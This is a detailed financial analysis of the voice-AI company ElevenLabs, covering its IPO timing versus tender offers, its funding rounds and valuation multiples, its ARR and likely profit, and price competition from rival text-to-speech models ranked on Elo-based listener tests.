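Oura's experience is a warning about poor timing. It made its filing public in early September, so competitors can now read its accounts, but it has raised no money from an IPO. The argument for listing early is stronger if ElevenLabs aims only to be ready by mid-2027 and keeps its draft prospectus confidential. It could then list if the market was strong, or wait without having revealed anything. ElevenLabs would pay for some preparation a year early, but that cost is modest for a company of its size.

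### Why ElevenLabs might not need to list

An IPO raises money for a company and lets its shareholders sell their shares. ElevenLabs already does both with private investors, through funding rounds and tender offers.

Staniszewski is keen on tender offers partly because of his time at Palantir, where employees' shares were hard to sell for nearly 15 years. In a September 2025 interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *ElevenLabs hits $200M ARR and launches $100M tender offer at $6.6B valuation* (2025), he said he wanted employees to have frequent chances to sell shares so that they could plan five to ten years ahead instead of waiting for the company to list or be acquired. ElevenLabs promised "continuous liquidity opportunities" when it announced that year's tender offer.

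Stripe, which is much older and larger than ElevenLabs, has used repeated share sales in this way. If ElevenLabs did the same, it could avoid the pressure of quarterly results for many more years. But Staniszewski still wants an IPO, and he has presented tender offers as a way to keep staff, which is useful whether or not the company lists.

### How a tender offer works, and what it keeps private

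In a typical tender offer, the company and one or more lead investors agree on a price per share and a total amount. The company decides who may sell and how much, often a fixed percentage of the shares each person has fully earned. It then sends the terms to those shareholders, who have a few weeks to decide. American rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. If shareholders offer more than the buyers have agreed to take, the company usually reduces everyone's sale by the same proportion. For example, if shareholders offer $450 million of shares in a $300 million sale, each person sells two-thirds of what they offered.

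A tender offer requires no prospectus. The buyers can ask to see the company's accounts but normally have to keep them confidential, and the public learns only what the company chooses to announce. A private primary round doesn't require a company to publish its accounts either, so The Next Web's *ElevenLabs in talks for tender offer at $22bn valuation, doubling February mark* (2026) overstates the difference when it says that a tender offer produces a new valuation without the disclosure that comes with raising fresh equity. An IPO would require much more disclosure than either. With a tender offer, ElevenLabs can announce a valuation of $22 billion without revealing its profit margins, its biggest customers or how it calculates ARR.

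Privacy is less attractive to employees, who may have to decide whether to sell their shares while knowing much less about the company than the buyers do. A listed company has to give every shareholder the same basic information.

### What tender offers cannot replace

The $300 million sale is small relative to the company, covering about 1.4% of the shares at a $22 billion valuation. Anthropic sold about 6% of itself in its public offering, and the same percentage of ElevenLabs would be worth over $1.3 billion. Divided equally among more than 800 employees, the whole $300 million would come to less than $375,000 each, and some of it went to existing investors. Payments must have varied widely, since early employees own far more shares than recent ones. ElevenLabs does not appear to have published the limit on what each person could sell.

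An IPO does not let employees sell all their shares at once either. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). But once such restrictions end, employees of a listed company can generally sell whenever they like, apart from the weeks around financial results. ElevenLabs' employees have to wait for the company to organise another sale, and it could stop doing so in a bad year, when some of them might most need the money.

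Another weakness is that a few investors negotiate the price with the company, and employees can only accept or refuse it. Sequoia Capital and Iconiq, which led the 2025 tender offer, already owned shares. They had reason to want a low price for the shares they were buying and a high valuation for the ones they held, so it is hard to know whether their position raised or lowered the price. Outside investors led the 2026 sale, which makes its price somewhat more convincing. On a stock exchange, thousands of buyers and sellers set the price every day, although the swings in Anthropic's shares suggest that this price is not always a steady measure of what a company is worth.

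Early investors will eventually need more cash than tender offers can provide. Venture capital firms invest money from pension funds, universities and other backers through funds that typically last about ten years, sometimes with a short extension. A fund that started in 2021 and backed ElevenLabs soon after its founding would be due to return its backers' money around 2031. If it owned 5% of the company, its stake would be worth $1.1 billion at the latest valuation, nearly four times the size of the entire 2026 tender offer. The fund could sell to another private investor, but it would probably have to accept a lower price for such a large block.

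This is not yet urgent, because an IPO in 2028 or 2029 would leave such a fund two or three years to sell its shares gradually. But Terrats reports that backers who missed out on Anthropic are asking venture firms where their AI returns are, which could make some of ElevenLabs' investors impatient. Iconiq is under less pressure. It held roughly 2% of Anthropic at that company's last private round, according to Garfinkle, and can start selling that stake in the coming months. Staying private would become difficult in the early 2030s, so the case for it supports only a long delay in listing.

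Staying private would not shield ElevenLabs from a slump in AI shares either. Wellington and T. Rowe Price, which led its latest tender offer, can compare its price with those of listed companies. Klarna was private throughout its collapse in value. OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion private round even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it wants to raise, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini cited. ElevenLabs needs far less money, so it should find buyers more easily, but it would probably have to accept a lower price too.

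### Evidence that would favour each course

An IPO in the autumn of 2027 would look attractive if several AI software companies worth between $10 billion and $50 billion listed in the first half of that year and still traded above their offer prices months later. Those listings would be a better guide than Anthropic's because the companies would be closer to ElevenLabs in size. A successful OpenAI listing would also help if fund managers were still willing to buy more AI shares afterwards. The case would be stronger still if private investors became less generous while public demand stayed strong, for example if the $33 billion round failed or closed at a much lower valuation.

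The next tender offer, due around September 2027 if ElevenLabs keeps to its yearly pattern, will be a good test of the case for staying private. If employees can sell all the shares they want to, at a price set by new outside investors, that would suggest the company can manage without an IPO for several more years. If the sale is cancelled, employees can sell far fewer shares than they want to, or early investors openly look for ways to sell their stakes, that would suggest the opposite.

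As of early December 2026, the evidence favours staying private for at least another year. ElevenLabs has just completed a $300 million tender offer and is discussing a higher valuation, while several smaller companies that tried to list this autumn have had to postpone.

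## What investors have paid, and what the revenue supports

The $33 billion valuation under discussion is three times the valuation at which investors bought in February 2026, but ElevenLabs' ARR has only about doubled since then. Until September, valuation and ARR had risen roughly together. A buyer at $33 billion would pay much more for each dollar of ARR than earlier investors did.

### Every round and tender

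The table lists each share sale since 2022 and the talks that Bloomberg reported in November. The five primary rounds total $781 million, counting the latest at its initial $500 million. ElevenLabs (2026) gave the same total when it announced that round.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead buyers | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 million | $9 million | Credo Ventures | New |
| June 2023 | $19 million | About $100 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross | New |
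| January 2024 | $80 million | $1.1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross | New |
| January 2025 | $180 million | $3.3 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Iconiq | New |
| September 2025 | $100 million | $6.6 billion | Sequoia Capital, Iconiq | Existing |
| February to May 2026 | More than $550 million | $11 billion | Sequoia Capital | New |
| Spring 2026 | $100 million | Not announced | Not announced | Existing |
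| September 2026 | $300 million | $22 billion | Wellington, T. Rowe Price | Existing |
| Early 2027 (talks) | Not reported | $33 billion | Not reported | Probably new |

The spring 2026 tender offer attracted little notice. ElevenLabs (2026) mentioned it near the end of a May post about new investors and did not give the price, which was probably close to the $11 billion valuation at which those investors bought in. Counting that sale, the company has held three tender offers in about a year, so the next could come well before September 2027. Only staff who had worked there for more than a year could sell in the first one, according to Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs confirms employee share sale at $6.6BN valuation*.

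Every valuation since January 2024 has been a multiple of $1.1 billion, which Stanciuc describes as a habit and a nod to the company's name. Investors would not agree to a price they thought badly wrong just to keep the pattern, but the habit suggests that the figures are rounded to fit it, so the difference between $20 billion and $22 billion means little.

A valuation also treats every share as worth what the latest buyer paid, which is often not quite true. Buyers in the February round received preferred shares, whose holders usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold for a low price. Staff typically own ordinary shares, which lack that protection and are worth somewhat less, so the $11 billion figure probably overstated the company's value a little. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones at an IPO, which removes the difference. If the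 buyers in September's tender offer took ordinary shares from staff, their $22 billion valuation was less likely to be overstated for this reason.

### Who led the $500 million round, and how much it raised

Some reports say Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Iconiq all led the February round. ElevenLabs names only Sequoia as the leader. Bloomberg did the same on the day of the announcement and listed the other two as participants.

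The confusion probably comes from how much the other two bought. Existing shareholders often have a "pro-rata" right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage of the company. ElevenLabs described the purchases by Andreessen Horowitz and Iconiq as "super pro-rata", meaning both bought more than that. The two firms had also led the previous round together, in January 2025. But a lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms, and often takes a board seat. Sequoia got the board seat, so the company's account is more credible.

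The round grew after February because ElevenLabs accepted money in stages, known as closings. On 12 March a fund run by the brokerage Robinhood bought just under $20 million of new shares, according to Robinhood (2026). By the third closing, on 5 May, the round had raised more than $550 million, according to Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs adds BlackRock, Nvidia and Jamie Foxx to $550M+ Series D* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026). That brings the company's lifetime total of new money to more than $831 million. Sacra's profile still gives the February figure.

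The later closings added many well-known investors but little money. BlackRock, Wellington, D.E. Shaw and Schroders joined, along with several large companies and more than 30 actors, musicians, athletes and entertainment executives. If the original $500 million included none of their money, they and Robinhood's fund may have invested little more than $50 million in total. In June, Poland's state investment fund took an $11 million stake, The Next Web reported.

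### The investors' reasons

Nearly all the investors who have publicly explained their purchases talk about voice agents. Rob Mazzoni of Wellington predicted in May that every major enterprise would talk to its customers through AI agents, and that the companies behind those agents would become "critical global infrastructure". Sequoia's Andrew Reed praised ElevenLabs' range, from research and creative tools to voice agents for large businesses.

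Emma Norchet of T. Rowe Price gave a more specific reason in ElevenLabs' September announcement. She called the company's combination of research, product and deployment "an important structural advantage", because the team can make improvements "at every layer of the stack". ElevenLabs trains its own speech models, builds the agent software that runs on them, and sends engineers to adapt both for each customer. If a bank's voice agent keeps mishearing account numbers, ElevenLabs can change the model itself, while a rival that rents its speech model has to wait for the supplier to fix it. The advantage is real, though its value depends on how long ElevenLabs' models stay better than cheaper ones.

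Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, seems to be the only investor to have given a financial reason for investing. It wrote in *Investing in ElevenLabs* (2026) that the company had "one of the strongest financial profiles" it had seen at that scale. Lightspeed would have studied the accounts before investing, so the remark deserves some weight. But it had just bought shares, and it published no margin or profit figure.

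Nvidia, Salesforce, Santander, KPN and Deutsche Telekom are both new shareholders in ElevenLabs and customers. Karine Peters, who runs Deutsche Telekom's investment arm, called voice "the highest-stakes channel for any customer interaction". Customers have seen how well the product works on real calls, so their decision to invest is more informative than a celebrity's. But their shareholdings also make the revenue harder to judge, because a company that owns shares in its supplier has a reason to buy more from it. A prospectus would show whether any single customer provides a tenth or more of revenue.

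None of these investors explained why the price was right. Even if voice agents become as common as Mazzoni expects, ElevenLabs could be worth half the valuation at which he invested.

### What the arrival of big fund managers signals

BlackRock, Wellington and T. Rowe Price all invest mostly in listed shares. Wellington's purchases are the most informative. It had invested by May at a valuation of $11 billion, could presumably follow ElevenLabs' results as a shareholder, and then helped lead a purchase at twice the price in September. It probably would not have done so if the results had been disappointing. But it also stood to gain from a high price, which doubled the reported value of its earlier shares.

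BlackRock's investment is weaker evidence because the firm manages more than $10 trillion and its share of the later closings was probably small. ElevenLabs did not name BlackRock or Sequoia among the buyers in September, but it listed only some of the existing investors who took part.

Investment by these firms doesn't reliably indicate when a company will go public. BlackRock and T. Rowe Price both invested in the data software company Databricks in 2019, and it was still private in March 2026. They also haven't promised to buy more shares when ElevenLabs lists. Six investors bought shares in ElevenLabs for the first time in September: Goldman Sachs, EQT, GIC, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Sapphire Ventures and BDT & MSD. Goldman Sachs has an additional reason to want a stake because it earns fees from running IPOs.

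Mutual fund disclosures could make ElevenLabs' price easier to follow before an IPO. American mutual funds have to publish their holdings, including shares in private companies, and what they think those holdings are worth. If T. Rowe Price put its ElevenLabs shares into such a fund, outsiders would see its estimate change from quarter to quarter, and a cut would be an early warning that the company's value may have fallen.

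Robinhood's fund, whose shares trade in New York, offers a cruder version of the same thing. Schwartz (2026) pointed out that its shareholders won't see the finances of the companies it invests in, and that its prospectus warns of "uncertainty as to the value" of its investments. The fund also owns stakes in companies such as Stripe and Revolut, so its share price could fall for reasons unrelated to ElevenLabs.

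### Did growth slow in the second half of 2026?

ElevenLabs took about 20 months from its first product to reach an ARR of $100 million, another ten to reach $200 million, and about five more to pass $300 million. Staniszewski gave these milestones in a Bloomberg interview in January, which Gülen (2026) summarises in *ElevenLabs rockets to $330 million in annual revenue*. The figures since September 2025 come from several sources, some more reliable than others.

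| Date | ARR | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over $200 million | ElevenLabs, which had passed it "earlier this year" |
| End of 2025 | Over $330 million, or $350 million | ElevenLabs, in January and in May |
| End of March 2026 | About $450 million | An estimate by Sacra |
| End of April 2026 | Over $500 million | ElevenLabs |
| June 2026 | $600 million | An estimate by Sacra |
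| September 2026 | $600 million | ElevenLabs, according to Stanciuc |
| November 2026 | $700 million | One unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg |

In January and February the company said its ARR at the end of 2025 was "over $330 million", and in May it said $350 million. The two figures are compatible, but a company that had reached $350 million would not normally announce the lower one. It may have counted some December contracts late, or changed how it calculates ARR. The revision doesn't look like an attempt to impress, because a higher starting point makes the growth that followed look slower. But it shows that a company can revise its ARR by 6% without explaining why.

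Growth appears to have slowed sharply after June. The next table uses the higher starting figure.

| Period in 2026 | Change in ARR | Added per month | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | $350 million to $500 million | $37.5 million | 9% |
| May and June | $500 million to $600 million | $50 million | 10% |
| July to November | $600 million to $700 million | $20 million | 3% |

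The June figure is the least reliable. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs’ CEO on hitting ~$600m revenue and outrunning the AI labs* gave a similar number in early July, but called it "reported" and approximate. If ARR was $560 million at that point, part of the apparent slowdown comes from rounding. The company may equally have passed $600 million some time before it reported that figure in September.

It is safer to compare growth rates without the June and September figures. From the end of April to late November, ARR rose from $500 million to $700 million, or about 5% a month. Even if the November figure was rounded down from just under $750 million, growth was about 6% a month, compared with at least 9% in the first four months of the year. So percentage growth slowed, provided that Bloomberg's source was right. The amount added each month also fell, though with the most generous rounding it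 fell only from $37.5 million to about $36 million.

Some slowing is normal as a company gets bigger, and growth of 5% a month still compounds to 78% a year. Since June, however, the pace has been equivalent to about 45% a year, which would be excellent for a large listed company but is low for one asking investors to pay 47 times its ARR.

### Which customers the growth came from

Large organisations have driven most of the growth. In September 2025 ElevenLabs said that it was "rapidly approaching" an even split between them and customers who sign up online themselves. A year later it put the large organisations' share at 55%, up from 40%. The 40% figure means the split had been less even than the company's earlier wording suggested.

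These shares give a rough estimate of how fast each group grew. If ARR was about $230 million in September 2025, large organisations provided about $92 million of it and other customers about $138 million. A year later, large organisations provided 55% of $600 million, or $330 million, more than three and a half times as much. Other customers provided $270 million, nearly twice as much. Revenue from both groups has grown quickly, but much of it still comes from customers who can leave more easily.

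The voice agent business has grown fastest. ElevenLabs said in September that ElevenAgents' ARR had more than tripled since February. The company didn't give the amount, but its total ARR rose by roughly $220 million over those months. If no other product shrank, ElevenAgents can't have added more than that, so its ARR was below about $110 million in February and $330 million in September. ElevenAgents therefore made up at most about half of total ARR in September, even though investors give voice agents as their main reason for buying.

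### How many times revenue

Dividing a valuation by yearly revenue gives a revenue multiple, which lets investors compare companies of different sizes. The multiples below use ARR, which the company usually reports as "over" a given figure, so the true multiples are slightly lower.

| Date | Valuation | ARR | Valuation divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6.6 billion | $200 million | 33 |
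| February 2026 | $11 billion | $330 million | 33 |
| September 2026 | $22 billion | $600 million | 37 |
| November 2026 (talks) | $33 billion | $700 million | 47 |

The valuation therefore grew about as fast as the business for a year. If ARR was already $350 million in February, the multiple for that month falls to 31 and the later increase is a little steeper.

The $33 billion round would not start until the first quarter of 2027. If ElevenLabs adds between $20 million and $30 million of ARR a month, ARR would be about $800 million by the end of March and the multiple would be 41. For the multiple to return to September's 37, ARR would have to reach $900 million, which means adding $50 million a month. The company seems to have added that much in May and June, but not since.

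Stanciuc called the price steep next to the company's peers. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, was valued at $4 billion in January 2026, or 29 times its yearly revenue of about $140 million. ElevenLabs sold shares at a similar multiple the following month, 33 times ARR. Its price looks steep next to Synthesia's only if one compares ElevenLabs in November with Synthesia in January. The French AI developer Mistral was valued at €21 billion in September. That is more than 50 times the $400 million in revenue it had passed early in the year, although its revenue had probably grown by then.

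Listed companies are a more demanding comparison, because anyone can check their revenue and sell their shares. In early September 2025, when ElevenLabs held its first tender offer, the data company Snowflake traded at about 17 times its latest quarterly revenue, annualized. That revenue had grown 32% in a year. Palantir, which had grown 48%, traded at roughly 90 times. ElevenLabs was priced at 33 times its ARR, which had about doubled in ten months. Its price was not extravagant by that standard, but Palantir was one of the most expensive large companies on the American market, and few software companies have kept such a multiple for long.

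Another way to judge the price is by how fast ElevenLabs would have to grow to justify it. For a buyer at $33 billion to earn 15% a year for five years, the company would have to be worth about $66 billion at the end. At ten times revenue, a good multiple for a large software company, that would take $6.6 billion in annual revenue. Revenue would have to grow from $700 million by about 57% a year, and faster if the company issued new shares in the meantime. A buyer at $22 billion in September needed growth of about 49% a year.

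ElevenLabs has grown faster than 57% a year since April, but slower than that since June. Its revenue therefore reasonably supports a valuation of $22 billion, on terms similar to those earlier investors accepted. It supports $33 billion only if growth picks up again or the business is unusually profitable. Investors' eagerness may explain the rest of the increase. Stanciuc reported that some want the round to start sooner, and suggested that the gains Anthropic's early backers made from its IPO may be encouraging them.

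### From ARR to recognised revenue

The ARR figures allow a rough estimate of recognised revenue. If ARR rose steadily from $330 million to $700 million over the first eleven months of 2026, it averaged $515 million, which works out to revenue of about $43 million a month, or $470 million over the eleven months. The total was probably nearer $500 million, because ARR grew faster in the first half of the year and so spent more months at a high level than a steady rise would imply. A valuation of $33 billion is about 65 times recognised revenue for the past twelve months.

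The same gap existed in 2025. Manhattan Venture Research, part of an investment firm that deals in private companies' shares, projected revenue of $207 million to $220 million for that year, about two-thirds of the ARR ElevenLabs reported at year-end.

ElevenLabs' pricing also makes its ARR harder to interpret. Customers can buy credits in advance and use them up as they generate speech or run voice agents, according to Stripe, which supplies ElevenLabs' billing software. Suppose a customer buys $120,000 of credits in January and uses $5,000 of them that month. ElevenLabs has received $120,000 in cash but earned only $5,000 of revenue. Its ARR from this customer could be $120,000 if it treats the purchase as a yearly contract, or $60,000 if it multiplies January's use by twelve. Both methods are defensible, and ElevenLabs has not published which one it uses.

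Multiplying a month's use by twelve is also risky when use is uneven. A shop's voice agents may handle far more calls in November, before Christmas, than in February. An ARR figure based on a busy month would then exceed what the company earns over the following year, even if it lost no customers.

### An estimate of profit, and a search for the accounts

In late 2025 Forbes estimated that ElevenLabs had earned $193 million in revenue and $116 million in profit over the previous twelve months. The revenue figure is credible because Staniszewski's ARR milestones imply roughly $190 million for the twelve months to November 2025, if ARR rose steadily between them.

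The profit estimate is much harder to accept. It is 60% of revenue, which leaves only $77 million for all costs. ElevenLabs grew from 70 employees to more than 330 in the year to September 2025, so it averaged perhaps 200. At $225,000 each for pay, taxes and benefits, they would have cost $45 million. The remaining $32 million would have had to cover computing, marketing, offices, lawyers and payments to the owners of voices. That is barely possible for a company with very efficient models, and only if the estimate leaves out large items such as shares given to staff.

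If Forbes meant profit after tax, the figure is even less plausible. At the British corporation tax rate of 25%, the company would have needed $155 million before tax, which leaves less than $40 million for costs. Tax reliefs could lower the pre-tax profit required, but probably not by enough to make the figure plausible. The estimate is most likely closer to cash earnings before tax and share awards. ElevenLabs has not published group accounts, so Forbes presumably relied on people with knowledge of the company or on assumptions about its costs.

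Share awards could make a large difference to reported profit, because accounting rules count them as a cost even though no cash leaves the company. When existing investors buy shares from staff for more than the shares are worth, American rules generally treat the excess as pay too. Existing investors led the $100 million tender offer of September 2025, so part of that money could appear as an expense in that year's accounts.

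British companies have to file accounts at Companies House, the public register, but the 2024 accounts of Eleven Labs Ltd do not report its turnover. The company used the shorter form allowed for small companies. Companies House's *Company Overview for ELEVEN LABS LTD (13826669)* lists it as a software developer incorporated on 4 January 2022. It had 22 employees, £629,000 in the bank and total assets of £1.31 million in 2024, according to Endole's *Eleven Labs Ltd*, a summary of the filings.

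ElevenLabs had raised about $100 million by then and its ARR had passed $100 million, so it clearly held most of its money outside Eleven Labs Ltd. That company has a single shareholder, so it appears to be a subsidiary. Its parent is probably the American company Eleven Labs Inc., and private American companies do not have to publish accounts. The British subsidiary's 2025 accounts were due by 30 September 2026, but even full accounts would cover only a small part of the group.

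### The audited figures that would settle the price

Recognised revenue for 2026 would be the best check on ARR. If the ARR figures are sound, the company should report about $530 million to $560 million for the full year. A total of $450 million would mean that ARR had overstated the business by at least 15%, and the revenue multiple at a $33 billion valuation would be correspondingly higher than it looks.

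Gross profit, the revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, matters just as much. For ElevenLabs, those costs are mainly computing and payments to voice owners. Software companies often keep about 80% of revenue as gross profit, while AI companies that pay heavily for computing can keep far less. If ElevenLabs keeps 80%, a valuation of $33 billion is 59 times its yearly gross profit. If it keeps 50%, the multiple is 94, and comparing its revenue multiple with those of ordinary software companies would make it look much cheaper than it is.

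The notes to the accounts would show how much revenue customers have committed to by contract but the company has not yet earned. A large amount would mean that much of the $700 million is secure for a year or more, while a small one would mean that ARR is mostly recent use scaled up to a year, which customers could reduce the next month without breaking a contract. Companies usually also publish how much existing customers increase or cut their spending each year. Auditors don't check that figure, but investors could compare it with the audited revenue.

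Investors could check Forbes's estimate against the cash flow statement and the cost of share awards. If ElevenLabs still had a margin close to 60% after growing to more than 800 employees, it could be worth $33 billion even with slower growth. At $700 million of yearly revenue, a 60% margin would produce $420 million of profit before tax, and the valuation would be 79 times that profit, compared with 471 times at a 10% margin.

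## Whether AI voices become cheap and common

A high profit margin would help justify ElevenLabs' valuation, but only if the company can keep its prices roughly where they are now. Several rivals already sell speech of similar quality for much less.

### The doubters' case

A synthetic voice can't sound more human than a person does, so speech quality has a ceiling. As more models approach it, listeners hear less difference between them and buyers start to choose by price. *ElevenLabs quality versus cheaper rivals*, from the research firm Sacra, describes customers who already send their valuable calls to the best-sounding model and the rest to the cheapest acceptable one. Switching is often easy because a customer can replace one text-to-speech model with another without rebuilding much else.

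Large AI developers can also include voices in products that people already use. On 2 December 2026 Google launched Gemini 4 Live, a model that listens and replies in speech, together with a model for live translation. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* that Gemini 4 Live is available in the Gemini app and Search, and that the translation model is arriving in Google Translate and the video-calling service Meet. Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, advertise more than 2,000 voices. Google can accept a small profit on speech if it brings customers to its cloud or its assistant, but ElevenLabs has no such second business to make up for low profits.

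Anyone can download open-weight models and run them for little more than the cost of the computing power. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, called the pace of new speech releases "incredible" in its *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026). Dina relayed in November that Bloomberg had named Alibaba's open Qwen model and Fish Audio, a Palo Alto company, as competitors to ElevenLabs.

Falling prices would especially hurt a company that investors value for its growth. If the price of a minute of speech halved over two years, customers would have to use about 2.2 times as many minutes each year as the year before for revenue to grow at the 57% a year that a $33 billion valuation requires. A price drop before the IPO would show up in the prospectus and lower the offer price, while one soon afterwards would leave the new public shareholders with the loss.

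### How listeners' votes become a score

The best independent evidence on quality comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It plays a listener two clips of the same text, generated by different models, without revealing which model made which. The listener must choose one and cannot call a tie. Most of the ratings come from a paid panel, and for English its members are native speakers living in the United States or Britain, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*.

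Artificial Analysis then looks for the set of scores that best explains all the votes. It uses the Elo scale, which chess players know from their own ratings. Only the difference between two scores matters. If model A scores *d* points more than model B, the expected share of listeners who prefer A is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

When two models have equal scores, listeners prefer each one 50% of the time. The higher-scoring model is preferred 57% of the time with a 50-point lead, 64% with a 100-point lead, and 76% with a 200-point lead. So a model can rank several places above another even though nearly half of listeners prefer the lower-ranked one.

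The test has limits for a buyer of voice agents, because listeners judge finished clips and the scores don't measure how well a model handles a customer's interruptions in a live call. The main ranking also uses each supplier's own stock voices, so some votes may go to a pleasant voice rather than a better model. Artificial Analysis runs a second ranking, the Controlled Voice Arena, in which every model copies the same recorded speakers.

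### Where Eleven v4 stands

ElevenLabs had been falling in the rankings before it released Eleven v4. Its previous best model, Eleven v3, was third with 1,176 points in a version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* from around June 2026. By early August, newer models had pushed it down to tenth, although its score had barely changed, at 1,173. The leader by then was Simba 3.2, made by the reading-app company Speechify, with 1,229. On those scores, 58% of listeners would prefer Simba to Eleven v3.

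The leader changed often. The voice company Inworld held first place in the earlier version. Alibaba took it in early June, when only 24 points separated the top five models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026). Alibaba led again on 20 July with Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS，登顶Artificial Analysis榜首* (2026). Speechify was ahead less than two weeks later.

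ElevenLabs launched Eleven v4 on 28 September. In *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) said that Artificial Analysis ranked it first and that about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind tests, ranging from 65% to 81% depending on the competitor.

Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the independent rankings, unless the competitors were weak or the scripts suited v4. A 75% preference corresponds to a lead of about 190 points. In August, the model 190 points behind the leader ranked 58th, in the bottom half of the table, and v4 would need to have opened a gap that large over its best rival in one release. The company probably tested emotional scripts, which v4 was built to perform. On ordinary clips, its lead is more likely a few tens of points, since that is how far apart the top models were all summer.

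Alibaba has meanwhile released a successor, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS, which ranked first in the Controlled Voice Arena with 1,177 points, according to *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一* from the financial news service 华尔街见闻. Scores from the two arenas aren't comparable, so this one doesn't show that the model is worse than Eleven v3, or how it compares with v4.

The doubters are therefore mostly right about quality. ElevenLabs can still make a model good enough to lead, but no company kept the lead for long in 2026. It may have a firmer advantage in languages. Eleven v4 supports more than 90, while Qwen-Audio-3.0 supports 16, plus 20 Chinese dialects. An English ranking is of limited use to a company that serves customers in Polish, Greek and Ukrainian.

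### What a million characters cost

Suppliers usually charge for text-to-speech by the character, and a minute of speech takes about 825 characters. The table gives list prices and scores from early August 2026, before v4. The last column applies the Elo formula to each model's score.

| Model | Score | Price per million characters | Price per minute of speech | Listeners expected to prefer Eleven v3 |
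|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v3 | 1,173 | $100 | 8.3 cents | n/a |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 1,081 | $50 | 4.1 cents | 63% |
| Speechify Simba 3.2 | 1,229 | $10 | 0.8 cents | 42% |
| Alibaba Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 1,227 | $27.60 | 2.3 cents | 42% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1,212 | $18.30 | 1.5 cents | 44% |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 1,202 | $49 | 4.0 cents | 46% |
| Fish Audio S2.1 Pro | 1,139 | $15 | 1.2 cents | 55% |
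| OpenAI TTS-1 HD | 1,102 | $30 | 2.5 cents | 60% |
| Kokoro 82M (open-weight) | 1,055 | $0.65 | 0.05 cents | 66% |

Four of these rivals beat Eleven v3 and cost less, with Speechify costing a tenth as much. The Chinese company MiniMax also charged $100 for its best model, but few others charged that much. Big customers usually negotiate discounts, so the actual price gaps may be smaller.

The price gap matters more to customers who buy more speech. Narrating a ten-hour audiobook of about 500,000 characters would cost about $50 with Eleven v3 and $7.50 with Fish Audio's model, and a publisher may gladly pay the difference for a better reading. A call centre whose agents speak for a million minutes a month would pay $82,500 a month with Eleven v3 or about $12,400 with Fish Audio's model. Price pressure is therefore strongest in the high-volume work that ElevenLabs most wants.

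ElevenLabs seems to have responded to this already. Sacra wrote that it had historically cost about five times as much per minute as Cartesia, a start-up that specialises in fast speech for voice agents. On the August list, ElevenLabs' fast model, Flash v2.5, cost almost exactly the same as Cartesia's Sonic 3.5, which scores 121 points higher. Sacra may have counted more than speech synthesis, but the list prices of the two companies' most similar models no longer differ fivefold.

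The list also contains one good argument for ElevenLabs. OpenAI's TTS-1 HD, released in November 2023, scores five points more than Multilingual v2, the model behind much of ElevenLabs' early business, and costs less than a third as much. ElevenLabs still grew from almost nothing to an ARR of hundreds of millions of dollars, even though customers have had this cheaper alternative for three years. They must have valued something that neither the score nor the price captures, such as a large choice of voices, the ability to copy a particular one, or tools for editing the result.

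What is new is that the cheap models are now better than adequate, and there are many more of them.

### Alibaba's open model is not its best one

Alibaba appears in both parts of the doubters' case, which makes its open model look stronger than it is. The Qwen-Audio models that topped the rankings are a paid service. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranked Fish Audio S2 Pro first among open-weight models, with 1,123 points. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus scored over 100 points higher, so it would have taken that place if it were open-weight.

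Qwen3-TTS is the model that businesses can download. In a January 2026 technical report, the Qwen team described training it on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. It can copy a voice from three seconds of audio, and on an automated measure its copies matched the original speakers more closely than those of ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2. That measure doesn't capture whether people enjoy listening to the copies. Listeners' preferences on Artificial Analysis give Qwen3-TTS only 915 points and 81st place, which means that about 82% of listeners would prefer Eleven v3.

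Open-weight models as a group were not catching up in mid-2026 either. The best one trailed the overall leader by 87 points around June and by 106 in early August. Two months is too short to show a trend, and one strong release could close the gap. So far, open-weight models compete mainly on price. Kokoro costs 65 cents per million characters even when somebody else runs it. One listener in three would choose it over Eleven v3, and it is good enough for tasks like reading out a parcel's delivery time.

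### How a voice agent works

ElevenLabs responds that it sells much more than speech. When a customer phones a shop and says, "I'd like to return the shoes I bought last week," a voice agent goes through several steps before it replies.

A speech recognition model turns the sound into text as the customer talks. Another piece of software detects when the customer has finished, which is hard because people pause mid-sentence. A language model, the kind that powers chatbots, then processes the text along with the shop's instructions and return policy. It identifies that the order is needed, and the agent looks it up in the shop's systems. The language model writes an answer and a text-to-speech model speaks it, usually starting before the answer is complete.

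All of this has to happen quickly. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, and a two-second pause makes a caller wonder whether the line has gone dead. Staniszewski and Dabkowski report that Eleven v4 Turbo takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to start speaking, compared with 262 to 814 milliseconds for the competitors they tested. But speech generation is only the last step, and a slow language model or order system can cancel out the time saved.

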